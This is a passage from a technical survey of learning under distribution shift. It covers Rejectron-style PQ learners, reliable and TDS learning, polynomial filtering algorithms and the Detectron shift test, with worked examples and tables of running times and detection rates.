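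In their reply, Goldwasser and colleagues left a fuller evaluation to future work. The referee considered this insufficient, "particularly as it should not be a major effort on toy data". On a toy problem such as intervals, a computer can indeed find the best pair of classifiers exactly. The second referee treated the experiments as a proof of concept, and the meta-review did not mention them. The conference gave the paper a spotlight presentation.

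In the published paper, Goldwasser and colleagues say that a distinguisher may be adequate in some applications, but that guarantees require a more sophisticated algorithm. They also acknowledge that handwriting is less realistic than explicit images or medical scans.

Montasser later added an experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The task was to classify each digit as even or odd. The training images showed only the digits 0 to 5, while half of the test images showed 6 to 9. Abstaining is the sensible response to a 7, because a classifier can't learn from images of 0 to 5 that a 7 is odd.

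The distinguisher learned from 20,000 training images and 20,000 unlabelled test images, and Montasser measured the results on 8,000 further images, half from each distribution. These images were not used to choose S, so the results measure performance on later inputs, which the PQ guarantee covers. The comparison with SelectiveNet was also more thorough, with ten settings for the share of inputs to accept and six runs of each. The distinguisher achieved a better trade-off than SelectiveNet between rejections on P and errors on Q.

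But this experiment again used the one-round version. Since the task has only two classes, Montasser could have tried Rejectron itself, training a classifier to disagree with h on the test images. Experiments with neural networks trained this way came only in later work.

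## Learning efficiently without an exact error minimiser

The handwriting experiments replaced Rejectron's search with an ordinary distinguisher, but the proofs depend on the search, which needs an exact ERM in every round. Exact ERM takes far too long for many classes, so later researchers have looked for PQ learners that don't need it.

### Why the search is harder than ordinary training

If the labels are clean and C consists of halfspaces, linear programming can quickly find a base classifier h that fits all the training data, even with thousands of features. Finding disagreeing classifiers is harder because usually no classifier in C fits the artificial dataset, with its flipped test labels, so the ERM has to find the one with the lowest error. This is agnostic learning, the same problem that arises when any of the labels may be wrong.

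With two features, a computer can find the line with the fewest errors by trying lines through pairs of data points, and 20,000 points give about 200 million pairs. With ten features, each candidate boundary passes through ten points, so the same data give more than 10^36 candidates. Better methods help in some cases, but Klivans and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that exact error minimisation is NP-hard even for very simple classes, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Rejectron needs an exact error minimiser even when the training distribution is as simple as a Gaussian.

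A user could settle for an approximate search. The limit on rejections would still hold, because any classifier that scores above ε agrees with h on every training input, and each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. But the limit on errors would no longer be guaranteed, since Rejectron might stop because the search missed a high-scoring classifier, which might be f. The user could not detect this without test labels.

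### Reliable learning

In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that a reliable learner, a weaker tool than an ERM, is enough. They had defined reliable learners with Yishay Mansour in 2012 for tasks where one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A spam filter, for example, should almost never delete a genuine message, even if it lets some spam through.

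A positive reliable learner receives examples from a single distribution, with labels that may be arbitrarily wrong. Some classifiers in C produce no false positives on this distribution. Let opt₊ be the lowest false negative rate among them. With high probability, the learner must output a classifier with

- a false positive rate of at most ε,
- a false negative rate of at most opt₊ + ε.

A negative reliable learner does the same with the two kinds of mistake swapped. A class is reliably learnable if it has polynomial-time learners of both kinds.

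Rejectron's first round in the original interval example is a problem of this kind. The training inputs from 1 to 10 all have label 0, and h predicts 0 everywhere, so the test inputs all receive the flipped label 1. The best interval contains no training input and as many test inputs as possible, so a positive reliable learner would also find an interval such as [3.1, 3.9]. But if h gives some training inputs the label 1, the flipped test labels include both 0s and 1s. A reliable learner can't then do the required search, which must tolerate both kinds of mistake on the test inputs while avoiding both kinds on the training inputs.

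### The Slice-and-Dice algorithm

Kalai and Kanade's algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, avoids the two-sided problem by treating the inputs that h labels 0 separately from those that it labels 1:

1. Train h on the labelled data until its error rate on P is very low.
2. Take the inputs that h labels 0. Build a dataset in which half the examples are training inputs with their correct labels, and half are test inputs with the label 1.
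3. Run the positive reliable learner on this dataset. Reject every input in this part that the resulting classifier labels 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining test inputs until few are left or the new classifier would reject only a small share of them.
5. Do the same for the inputs that h labels 1, with a negative reliable learner and the label 0 for test inputs.

On the dataset in step 2, f has no false positives, because the training inputs carry f's own labels and every test input has label 1. The reliable learner must therefore find a classifier that gives label 1 to almost as many of the test inputs as f does. If this classifier gives label 1 to only a few, then f also gives label 1 to only a few, and the inputs f labels 1 are the only ones h gets wrong where it predicts 0.

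The limit on false positives keeps rejections on P low, because each classifier can mark only a tiny share of P's inputs that have correct label 0. The other rejected inputs are those that h labels 0 but whose correct label is 1, and these are rare because h has a low error rate on P.

Kalai and Kanade illustrate the need for slicing with four points in the plane. P produces only a point u and its reflection through the origin, −u. Q produces both of these points and a second pair, v and −v. The classifiers are lines through the origin, and the labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v. A learner should reject the second pair, but no line through the origin separates it from the first, since every such line puts u and −u on opposite sides. After slicing, each part contains one point from each pair, and a line through the origin can separate these two points.

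Slice-and-Dice also uses the training labels, unlike URejectron. Suppose again that the training inputs from 3 to 8 have label 1 and the others have label 0. In the part that h labels 1, the negative reliable learner searches for an interval that leaves out test inputs but no training input from 3 to 8. No such interval exists, so Slice-and-Dice, like Rejectron, accepts the test inputs at 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5, all of which URejectron rejected.

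Using a reliable learner instead of an exact error minimiser can take many more rounds. For an overall ε of 0.05, the proof gives each part a tolerance of 0.0125 and allows about 700 rounds in each, compared with at most 20 for Rejectron. In every round, the reliable learner must keep its false positive rate below about nine in a million. All these quantities are polynomial in 1/ε, which is enough for PQ learning, but Kalai and Kanade do not derive an explicit trade-off between errors and rejections like Rejectron's. Their theorem also covers only the PQ setting, so it gives no guarantee against an adversary who chooses the batch after seeing h.

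Kalai and Kanade suggest that a user could imitate a reliable learner with a standard classifier, for instance by giving negative examples a very high weight. This would make the method easy to run, but the proof would apply only if the classifier met the reliable learner's two limits.

### Which classes are easy and which are hard

Kalai and Kanade also proved the converse, that any PQ learner can be used as a reliable learner. To build a positive reliable learner, they train the PQ learner on the negative examples and give it the positive examples, without their labels, as test inputs. The new classifier outputs 0 where the PQ learner predicts 0, and 1 where the PQ learner predicts 1 or abstains.

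This works because every classifier in C without false positives labels all the training inputs 0, so any of them could be the PQ learner's target. The argument uses the one with the fewest false negatives. The PQ learner rarely rejects a negative example or labels it 1, which limits false positives. It also rarely labels a positive example 0 when the target labels it 1, which limits additional false negatives. The two problems are therefore equally hard up to polynomial factors, and PQ learning requires a tool at least as powerful as a reliable learner.

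The equivalence shows that Rejectron's ERM can be much harder to build than a PQ learner, most clearly for parity functions. Each input is a string of N bits, and f gives it label 1 if an odd number of the bits in some unknown set are 1. If 1100 has label 1 and 0110 has label 0, then 1010 must have label 1, because adding the first two strings bit by bit, without carrying, gives the third, and their labels add in the same way. A PQ learner can therefore answer whenever a new input is a sum of training inputs and abstain otherwise. It never makes an error, and with n training inputs it rejects on average at most N/(n + 1) of P, or 1% for 100 bits and 10,000 training inputs. By contrast, several cryptographic systems rely on the difficulty of agnostically learning parities.

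Majority functions are a less extreme case. Kalai and Kanade cite a 2014 reliable learner for them that runs in about 2^√N time, whereas the agnostic learners known at the time took about 2^N.

PQ learning can still be much harder than ordinary learning, for example with conjunctions. A conjunction gives label 1 only if certain bits have required values, as in "bit 2 is 1 and bit 5 is 0". Ordinary learning of conjunctions is easy. But a reliable learner for conjunctions would also solve the problem of learning DNF formulas, which give label 1 if at least one of several conjunctions does. Valiant posed this famous problem in 1984.

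Suppose a DNF formula with ten conjunctions labels the data. None of the ten produces a false positive, and at least one covers a tenth or more of the positive examples. A positive reliable learner must do almost as well as that conjunction, so it does slightly better than guessing. Boosting, a standard way to combine many weak classifiers, then produces an accurate one. Klivans and colleagues still described learning DNF formulas in polynomial time as an open problem in 2026.

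According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, researchers believe that reliable learning of halfspaces takes time exponential in at least √N if the training distribution P is arbitrary. An efficient PQ learner for halfspaces therefore needs either some restriction on P or more information about f.

### Accepting or refusing the whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, restricted P and also asked less of the learner. Their learner examines the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs, then either refuses the whole test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

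- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier has an error rate of at most ε on Q.
- Completeness: if P = Q, it accepts.

This is called TDS learning, short for testable distribution shift. Q may be any distribution, but most of the algorithms assume that P is a standard Gaussian or uniform over strings of N bits.

Any PQ learner can also do this job, by refusing the whole set if it would reject too many test inputs.

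The main method in the 2023 paper uses polynomials. Suppose f is a decision tree, which reaches a label by testing one bit at a time. If the tree makes at most 14 tests on any input, a polynomial whose terms each multiply at most 14 bits can represent it exactly. If a tree has 100 leaves and some lie deeper than that, we can cut it off after 14 tests. Labelling every cut 1 gives a polynomial that is never below f, and labelling every cut 0 gives one that is never above f. When the bits are uniformly random, at most 100/2^14, or 0.6%, of inputs reach a cut, so the two polynomials rarely differ. A pair like this sandwiches f, and the degree needed for a given average squared gap between the two determines how much computation the algorithm needs.

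For a class with sandwiching polynomials of degree k, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the average of every product of up to 2k features on the test inputs, and refuse the set if any average differs noticeably from its value under P.
2. Otherwise fit the best polynomial of degree k to the training labels and predict 1 or 0 according to its value.

The squared difference between two polynomials of degree k is a polynomial of degree 2k, so if all the averages match, its average is about the same on the test inputs as on P. The fitted polynomial is close to the lower sandwiching polynomial on P, so the two are also close on the test set. Since f lies between the two sandwiching polynomials, the learner can conclude without any test labels that the fitted polynomial is close to f there too.

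For halfspaces under a Gaussian P, matching averages alone would take time of order N^(1/ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Klivans and colleagues reduce this to N^O(log(1/ε)) for clean labels by considering two cases. If both labels appear in a large training sample, the learner can locate the boundary precisely and check that few test inputs fall near it. If all the labels are the same, it can't locate the boundary, but it can use low-degree averages to check that few test inputs lie far out in any direction. If that check passes, it can safely predict that label everywhere.

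The second case resembles the difference between Rejectron and the unanimity rule. Suppose N = 100 and the boundary lies at distance 10 from the origin in an unknown direction. Any two such halfspaces disagree on less than one Gaussian input in 10^21. Yet nearly half of all Gaussian inputs lie further than 10 from the origin, and for each of these inputs, some pair of halfspaces disagrees on the label. A learner that had to avoid every disputed input would refuse almost any test set. The learner only needs to show that no single candidate disagrees with the prediction on many test inputs.

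Some classes require huge samples even for whole-set learning. The 2023 paper proves this for convex sets under a Gaussian P and for monotone functions of random bits, where changing a bit from 0 to 1 never changes the label from 1 to 0. To reach an error rate of 10% or less when N is large, a learner needs at least 2^(0.04N) training inputs or at least that many test inputs. With 1,000 bits, that is about a trillion. Since a PQ learner can do the whole-set task, the same limit applies to PQ learning, even with a perfect ERM.

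### Tolerating a moderate shift

A learner that requires matching averages can refuse an entire test set because of a single input. Suppose one of 10,000 test inputs has a feature with value 1,000, and everything else follows the Gaussian P. The average square of that feature rises from 1 to about 101, so the learner refuses all 10,000 inputs.

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* replaces this test with a filter. The filter only has to limit how large the averages of squared polynomials can be, because errors on the test set can be large only if some squared polynomial has a much larger average there than under P. If one does, the algorithm finds such a polynomial p, rejects the inputs where p² exceeds some threshold, and repeats until no such polynomial remains.

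For example, suppose 90% of the test inputs follow a standard Gaussian in one feature and 10% have values near 8. The feature's average square is about 7.3, compared with 1 under P. Rejecting every value beyond 4 in either direction removes the cluster and only about 0.006% of P.

The user can choose the parameter α in the filter's theorem. With high probability, the fraction of inputs from P that the filter rejects is at most α times the total variation distance between P and Q, plus ε/2. On the accepted test inputs, the average of any squared polynomial of degree k is at most 200/α times its average under P. The distance is never more than 1, so setting α = ε/2 keeps the rejection rate on P to at most ε for any Q. With this choice and ε = 0.05, however, the averages on the accepted test inputs may be 8,000 times as large as on P, so the sandwiching polynomials must fit very closely.

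For several basic classes, including halfspaces and decision trees, this filter led to the first PQ learners whose running time is polynomial in N when ε and the classifier size are fixed. The same method gives whole-set learners that must accept if the total variation distance is at most of order ε. The table lists the running times, omitting constants and logarithmic factors in the exponents.

| Class | Training distribution | Rejecting single inputs | Accepting or refusing the whole set |
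|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces, clean labels | Gaussian | N^log(1/ε) | N^log(1/ε) |
| Halfspaces, imperfect labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | N^(1/ε⁴) | N^(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of r halfspaces, imperfect labels | Gaussian or uniform bits | N^(r⁶/ε⁴) | N^(r⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees with s leaves, imperfect labels | Uniform bits | N^log(s/ε) | N^log(s/ε) |

For clean halfspaces and decision trees, these running times grow only moderately as ε shrinks. For halfspaces with imperfect labels and ε = 0.05, the exponent 1/ε⁴ is 160,000, so the result has no practical use.

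Unlike Rejectron, these algorithms don't require an ERM, but they work only if P belongs to a known, well-behaved family. The filter requires that polynomials of degree k rarely take very large values under P, which holds for Gaussians and uniform bits. Hospital scans and photographs don't follow such simple distributions, but Rejectron's theorem applies to them because it holds for every P.

### Turning a whole-set learner into a PQ learner

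In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), Klivans and colleagues proved that choosing which test inputs to reject is at most polynomially harder than deciding whether to refuse the whole test set, if the learners must work for every P. The result holds for any class C of binary classifiers. Suppose a whole-set learner for C has an error limit of ε, fails with probability at most 1% and needs m examples in total. The theorem turns it into a PQ learner for C with error and rejection rates of order ε. The PQ learner runs the whole-set learner a number of times that is polynomial in m, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

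If the whole-set learner accepts, the PQ learner can use its classifier and reject nothing. If the whole-set learner refuses, it can distinguish a set of test inputs from a set of training inputs. The PQ learner must then turn that ability into a way of judging single inputs.

Suppose the learner examines 1,000 inputs at a time. It accepts a set drawn from P at least 99% of the time, but a set drawn from Q at most 98% of the time. Replacing the inputs from P with inputs from Q one by one lowers the acceptance probability by at least one percentage point in total, so at least one replacement lowers it by at least 0.001 percentage points. If the algorithm fixes the other 999 inputs, the learner becomes a test of whether a single input came from P or Q, although this test is only slightly better than a coin toss.

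The algorithm combines many such tests in a branching program, a kind of flow chart. Each input passes through a series of levels. At each level a test moves it either towards the "training" side or towards the "test" side, and the next test is built for the inputs that reach the same position. An input can finish in three ways:

- If almost no training inputs reach its position, the PQ learner rejects it. If almost no test inputs do, the learner accepts it, because any errors there hardly matter.
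- If it reaches the last level, the PQ learner accepts it on the training side and rejects it on the test side.
- If the whole-set learner accepts the inputs at its position as a set, the PQ learner accepts it too and uses the classifier that the whole-set learner supplies.

The boosting method AdaBoost would not work here because it reweights the inputs after each round. The whole-set learner might accept the reweighted test inputs and return a classifier that is accurate only under those weights. The branching program instead divides the inputs into regions, so a classifier that is accurate in one region remains useful there.

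The branching program requires an enormous amount of computation. It has on the order of m² log(1/ε) levels, for the same reason that detecting a very slight bias in a coin takes many tosses. With m = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 300 million levels, ignoring a constant factor. Classifying one new input can require running the whole-set learner at each level, whereas Rejectron only runs h and at most 20 disagreeing classifiers. The branching program also makes random choices, so it may accept an input on one run and reject it on another.

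The theorem is more useful for showing that whole-set learning is hard. Since PQ learning of conjunctions is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas, whole-set learning of conjunctions must be too. Similarly, whole-set learning of halfspaces is at least as hard as ordinary learning of intersections of about 1/ε halfspaces, and when the paper appeared, nobody had a polynomial-time algorithm for intersections of even two. The efficient whole-set learners of 2023 therefore depended on their assumptions about P.

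The theorem also can't turn those learners into PQ learners, because the branching program runs the whole-set learner on parts of P, and part of a Gaussian is no longer a Gaussian. Restricting P to a part does preserve properties that hold for every input, such as a minimum distance from the boundary of f.

### Asking for labels instead of restricting P

The same 2026 paper shows how to PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time for every P and Q. The learner can query the correct label of any point, including points that P never produces, but only before it receives the test inputs.

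The learner can closely estimate the direction of the boundary by asking about random points in all directions. It can then correctly classify every input that is not too near the boundary. Many training inputs may lie very near it, so the algorithm first transforms the data to move a reasonable share of them away. It classifies those, transforms the rest again and repeats this until it has covered almost all the training data. The resulting classifier makes no errors on the inputs it accepts, and the algorithm doesn't need unlabelled test inputs.

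The number of questions is polynomial but very large. With 100 features, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the paper's constants allow about two trillion. The points may also be meaningless to a person, since a radiologist, for example, can't say whether a random pattern of pixels is an abnormal scan. The method is therefore more plausible where a computer program or a physical measurement supplies the labels.

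### Iterative Chow filtering

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) again restricts the training distribution and extends PQ learning to much richer classes. Its filter requires sandwiching polynomials with only a small average gap, whereas the 2024 filter requires a small average squared gap. The new requirement is often much easier to meet because a polynomial can take huge values on a few inputs, and squaring makes these dominate the average.

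The user chooses a permitted rejection rate η and an error tolerance ε. Let k be the degree at which every classifier in C has sandwiching polynomials with an average gap of order εη under P. If the labels are clean, the theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rejection rate of at most η on P and an error rate of at most ε on Q. For fixed δ, the number of examples and the running time are polynomial in N^k, 1/ε and 1/η. With imperfect labels, the error bound grows in proportion to 1/η, as in the semi-agnostic bounds for other PQ learners.

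P must also be hypercontractive, which means that a polynomial's average size limits how often it can take extreme values. This holds for independent bits and for all log-concave distributions, a family of single-peaked distributions that includes the Gaussian.

The algorithm has two stages. It first fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and turns it into a base classifier h. It then filters the test inputs, treating those that h labels 1 separately from those that it labels 0, much as Slice-and-Dice does:

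1. Among the inputs with one of h's labels, look for a polynomial that is small on average on the training inputs but large on average on the accepted test inputs.
2. If there is one, find a threshold above which the share of test inputs is at least 1/η times the share of training inputs, and reject everything above it.
3. Repeat until no such polynomial remains for either label.

Averages of a polynomial over the inputs that a classifier labels 1 are called Chow parameters, after C. K. Chow, who also studied rejection in reading machines. The search in step 1 is a convex optimisation problem, which can be solved efficiently, so the algorithm never needs to find the classifier in C with the fewest errors.

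With η = 0.05, each filter removes at least 20 times as large a share of the test inputs as of the training inputs. The filters can't remove more than 100% of the test inputs, so together they remove at most about 5% of P. When the filtering stops, h's error rate on the accepted test inputs is at most about 20 times its error rate on P. If h is wrong on 0.1% of P, it is wrong on at most about 2% of Q, plus a small allowance for approximation.

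This is the same calculation as for the ideal set S*. A learner can't in general find S* from samples, but it can run this filter, which compares P and Q only in regions that degree-k polynomials can pick out.

The paper uses a small example to show why it compares the two distributions by ratio instead of requiring them to match. Suppose P is uniform from −1 to 1, Q is uniform from 0 to 1, and h labels a number 1 exactly when it is at least 0. A learner that rejects little of P must accept almost all of Q. Then h labels all the accepted test inputs 1 but only half of P, so its average label can't be the same on both. But no region is more than twice as likely under Q as under P, so h's error rate on Q is at most twice its error rate on P.

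The next table compares the running times with those of the best earlier PQ learners, for fixed error and rejection rates. A polynomial threshold function gives label 1 wherever a particular polynomial is positive.

| Class | Training distribution | Iterative Chow filtering | Best earlier PQ learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform bits | polynomial in N | 2^O(N) |
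| Polynomial threshold functions of any fixed degree | Gaussian | polynomial in N | exponential in a power of N |
| Any function of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave | polynomial in N | none |
| DNF formulas of size s | Uniform bits | N^O(log² s) | about N^√s |

The result for DNF formulas nearly matches what was possible for ordinary learning under uniform bits, where P = Q. However, it improves on the earlier method only for large formulas. Ignoring constants, the new exponent, log² s, is about 48 for s = 1,000, while the earlier one, √s, is about 32. For s = 1,000,000, they are about 191 and 1,000.

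"Polynomial in N" also leaves out a very steep dependence on the error and rejection rates. For threshold functions of degree 2 under a Gaussian P, the paper's bound on the degree k grows like 1/(εη)⁸, which is more than 10^20 when both rates are 5%. For a single halfspace, the bound grows like 1/(εη)², as with the 2024 filter. At the same rates, this is 160,000.

Rejectron needs far fewer examples for such classes. The class of degree-2 threshold functions on 100 features has a VC dimension of about 5,000, so Rejectron's sample size is large but not astronomical. However, it lacks a fast way to carry out the search. Iterative Chow filtering's search is efficient in principle, but it needs a suitable P and, in these examples, a degree too high to be usable. Its paper leaves open whether an efficient PQ learner must rely on sandwiching polynomials.

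## The Detectron: many classes and small test samples

Most fast PQ learners assume that P belongs to a known family, such as the Gaussians, which rules out photographs and medical scans. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced the Detectron, which avoids this assumption but gives up guarantees on errors. Like Rejectron, the Detectron searches for classifiers that disagree, but it finds them by ordinary training of neural networks or decision trees.

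The Detectron also examines a small sample of unlabelled test inputs as a whole, sometimes only ten, rather than rejecting individual inputs. It raises an alarm if h may have become unreliable on data of that kind, and the user can then withdraw or retrain h.

### Three objections to Rejectron

Ginsberg and colleagues complain that Rejectron handles only two classes, that each ERM call needs about n² examples, and that nothing controls overfitting.

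Rejectron is limited to two classes because, with three, a flipped label could be either of the other two. Ten test inputs then allow 2^10 = 1,024 artificial datasets, and 100 allow about 10^30. Running the ERM on all of them would find the highest-scoring classifier, because one dataset contains exactly the labels that this classifier gives wherever it disagrees with h. But a batch of ordinary size produces too many datasets for this to be feasible. URejectron avoids the problem but requires an ERM for pairs of classifiers.

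The n² figure is accurate, but a user can avoid it by weighting the training inputs instead of copying them. The copies repeat the n labelled examples the user already has, so they don't increase the number of examples the user must collect. Even with weights, the ERM call takes a lot of computation because of the contradictory labels.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem controls overfitting when the VC dimension is small compared with n, but the objection is justified for large neural networks. For a network with a VC dimension of ten million trained on 50,000 images, the theorem's limit on the rejection rate, ε*, is about 136, which is useless because a rate cannot exceed 1. Bringing the limit below 1 would require about 1.8 billion labelled images.

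A large network can also fit almost any labels on a dataset of ordinary size, so it could match every training label and still contradict h on nearly every test input, even if P = Q. Rejectron would then avoid errors by rejecting almost the whole batch. The Detectron accounts for this by measuring whether it is easier to train a network to disagree with h on the test inputs than on fresh inputs from P.

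### A loss for disagreement among several classes

Gradient training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change to a network's parameters usually changes none of its predicted labels. It lowers a smooth loss instead. For an input with correct label y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to y. The loss is close to 0 when p_y is close to 1 and grows without limit as p_y approaches 0.

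Training for disagreement by reversing the sign of the loss, so that training lowers ln p_y for the label y that h predicts, can fail because ln p_y has no lower limit. Training could keep reducing the total loss by lowering ln p_y on a single test input while the fit to the training data got worse.

Ginsberg and colleagues instead average over all the ways of flipping the label. With K classes, there are K − 1 labels other than y, and using label c as the target would give a cross-entropy of −ln p_c. The average of these is the disagreement cross-entropy:

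−(1/(K − 1)) × (sum of ln p_c over all classes c other than y).

With two classes, the sum has only one term, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for the flipped label, which Rejectron's artificial dataset also uses.

Suppose a network sorts tissue images into healthy, benign and malignant, and h labels a test image healthy. The classifier in training gives the image probabilities of 0.7 for healthy, 0.2 for benign and 0.1 for malignant. The ordinary cross-entropy for "healthy" is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The disagreement cross-entropy is

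−(ln 0.2 + ln 0.1)/2 = (1.61 + 2.30)/2 = 1.96.

If training could adjust the network's raw scores for this image directly, one step would change them in proportion to −0.7 for healthy, +0.3 for benign and +0.4 for malignant. The loss is lowest, at ln 2 (about 0.69), when healthy has probability 0 and the other two classes have 0.5 each.

### Weighing test inputs against training inputs

A disagreeing classifier must also keep fitting the training labels. With m test inputs, training therefore minimises

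(sum of cross-entropies on the training inputs) + λ × (sum of disagreement cross-entropies on the test inputs), where λ = 1/(m + 1).

This value of λ comes from a counting argument. Suppose each training error added exactly 1 to the loss and each agreement with h on a test input added λ. Disagreeing on all m test inputs would then lower the loss by m/(m + 1), which is less than one training error adds. The classifier with the lowest loss would therefore never make an extra training error in order to disagree more.

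Rejectron's weight Λ = n + 1 has the same purpose. It multiplies the training errors, whereas the Detectron divides the test loss by m + 1. When m = n, the weight of a training input relative to a test input is the same in both methods.

For cross-entropy the counting argument is only approximate, because the losses aren't limited to 0 and 1. Suppose m = 10 and the new classifier starts as a copy of h that gives each test input a probability of 0.998 for h's label and 0.001 for each of two others. Each test input then has a disagreement cross-entropy of 6.91. With λ = 1/11, the ten inputs contribute 6.28 to the total loss. Complete disagreement, with a probability of 0.5 on each of the other two labels, would reduce this to 0.63.

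That lowers the total by 5.65. If the classifier's probability for a training input's correct label drops from 0.99 to 0.4, so that it gets the input wrong, the total rises by only 0.91. Six such errors would raise it by less than 5.65. So λ, unlike Rejectron's Λ, doesn't guarantee that disagreeing classifiers fit the training data, and a user needs to check them on held-out labelled inputs.

### From disagreements to an alarm

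The Detectron trains a small ensemble of disagreeing classifiers and compares the result with what happens on ordinary data:

1. Train a classifier with the combined loss on the training data and the m test inputs.
2. Set aside the test inputs on which it disagrees with h, and train the next classifier on the rest. Repeat this for each member of the ensemble.
3. Record the disagreement rate, which is the share of the m test inputs on which at least one member disagrees with h.
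4. Carry out the same procedure 100 times, each time with m held-out inputs from P in place of the test inputs.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the test inputs is unusually high compared with these 100 calibration runs.

As in Rejectron, setting inputs aside makes each new classifier find new disagreement. Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, keeps the classifiers from memorising flipped labels.

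For a false alarm rate of 5%, the Detectron raises an alarm only if the test disagreement rate exceeds at least 96 of the 100 calibration values. If the test inputs also come from P, their disagreement rate is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 values, so it has a 5/101 chance, or just under 5%, of being in the top five. This argument doesn't involve the VC dimension, so it holds for any neural network.

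The disagreement rate is coarse, however, when there are few test inputs. With ten inputs, it can take only 11 values. Suppose three or more disagreements occur in 10% of samples from P, and four or more in 2%. A test limited to 5% false alarms must then require at least four disagreements, so it misses shifted samples that produce only three.

The Detectron's other test uses entropy, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. It averages the probabilities that h and the disagreeing classifiers give to each input, then compares the entropies of these averages with those from the calibration runs. If h and one other classifier both give an image probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy of the average is 0.39. If the other classifier gives 0.9 to a different class, the entropy rises to 0.86. Entropy also changes when a classifier becomes less certain without changing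 its label, which does not affect the disagreement rate.

Calibration takes a lot of computing. With a five-member ensemble, 100 calibration runs require up to 500 short training runs, but the user can reuse the results for every later sample of the same size.

### What an alarm covers and what silence leaves open

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls this kind of test "window-level" detection, in contrast to "sample-level" detection, which judges each input separately. A window-level test can't begin until enough inputs have arrived. At a clinic with five relevant scans a day, collecting ten scans takes two days and collecting 50 takes ten days, so a test that works with ten scans can give a warning eight days earlier than one that needs 50.

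The alarm applies to the whole sample. If 40 of 50 scans come from the usual scanner and 10 from a new one, the Detectron may raise an alarm, but the hospital can't tell from the alarm alone which scans to distrust. The inputs on which all the classifiers agree correspond to Rejectron's accepted set S, and a user could keep h's predictions only on those inputs. But Rejectron's limit on errors doesn't apply to this set, because the search is approximate.

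The Detectron also drops the other PQ guarantee, a low rejection rate on P, for single inputs. It instead limits how often a sample from P triggers an alarm, which resembles the completeness condition of TDS learning. It has no counterpart to the soundness condition, however, so the absence of an alarm doesn't imply a low error rate. If h is wrong on 30% of the test inputs but brief training fails to produce classifiers that disagree with h on those inputs, the Detectron raises no alarm.

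The false alarm limit also doesn't cover harmless shifts, because the ranking argument requires the test inputs to come from P itself. Searching for disagreement should help avoid false alarms on these shifts, because when the training labels determine the answers on the new inputs, a classifier can't easily disagree with h there without fitting the training data worse. Experiments are needed to show whether this holds for neural networks.

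### Detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 test inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested the Detectron on three known shifts that reduce accuracy. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of lymph node tissue from several hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The UCI heart disease data contain patient records from different hospitals. CIFAR-10.1 is a later attempt to recreate the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

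At a false alarm rate of 5% and with ten test inputs, the better of the Detectron's two tests had a detection rate of 0.97 on Camelyon17, 0.45 on heart disease and 0.37 on CIFAR-10.1. The best competing methods reached 0.42, 0.15 and 0.33. But a user has to choose between the two tests in advance, and on heart disease the disagreement test reached only 0.24.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) repeats the disagreement test's results for all three sample sizes. The table compares them with results from the distinguisher and from the best competing method in each case. The distinguisher here raises an alarm if it can tell test inputs from training inputs better than chance.

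| Shift | Test inputs | Detectron (disagreement) | Distinguisher | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Camelyon17 | 20 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| UCI heart disease | 10 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| UCI heart disease | 20 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| UCI heart disease | 50 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
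| CIFAR-10.1 | 20 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

The first NeurIPS referee complained that the handwriting experiment never showed whether searching for disagreement adds anything. The comparison with the distinguisher shows that it clearly helps to detect a shift in a small sample. On CIFAR-10.1, the distinguisher does no better than chance even with 50 inputs, while the Detectron detects most of the shifted samples. The comparison doesn't settle which method would be better at rejecting single inputs.

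On the heart disease data, the distinguisher overtakes the disagreement test when the sample reaches 50 patients, probably because the hospitals' records differ in ways that become obvious in a larger sample. On CIFAR-10.1, the best competing method is an ordinary ensemble of networks that are not trained to disagree. With 10 or 20 inputs, the Detectron's lead over this ensemble is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 0.05 on each figure.

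*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses the Detectron for its shift tests, on the grounds that the method needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 test inputs. The table supports the claim about performance for the two image collections, but not for the heart disease data with 50 test inputs.

### Training for too long

The Detectron relies on a classifier learning to disagree with h sooner on shifted inputs than on inputs from P, where contradicting h conflicts with the training labels of similar inputs. Ginsberg and colleagues found that detection fails if training runs too long. A flexible network can eventually memorise the flipped label of each input in a small sample, wherever the sample comes from. The test can distinguish the two samples if a short run produces six disagreements out of ten on shifted inputs and one out of ten on inputs from P, but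 not if a long run produces ten out of ten on both.

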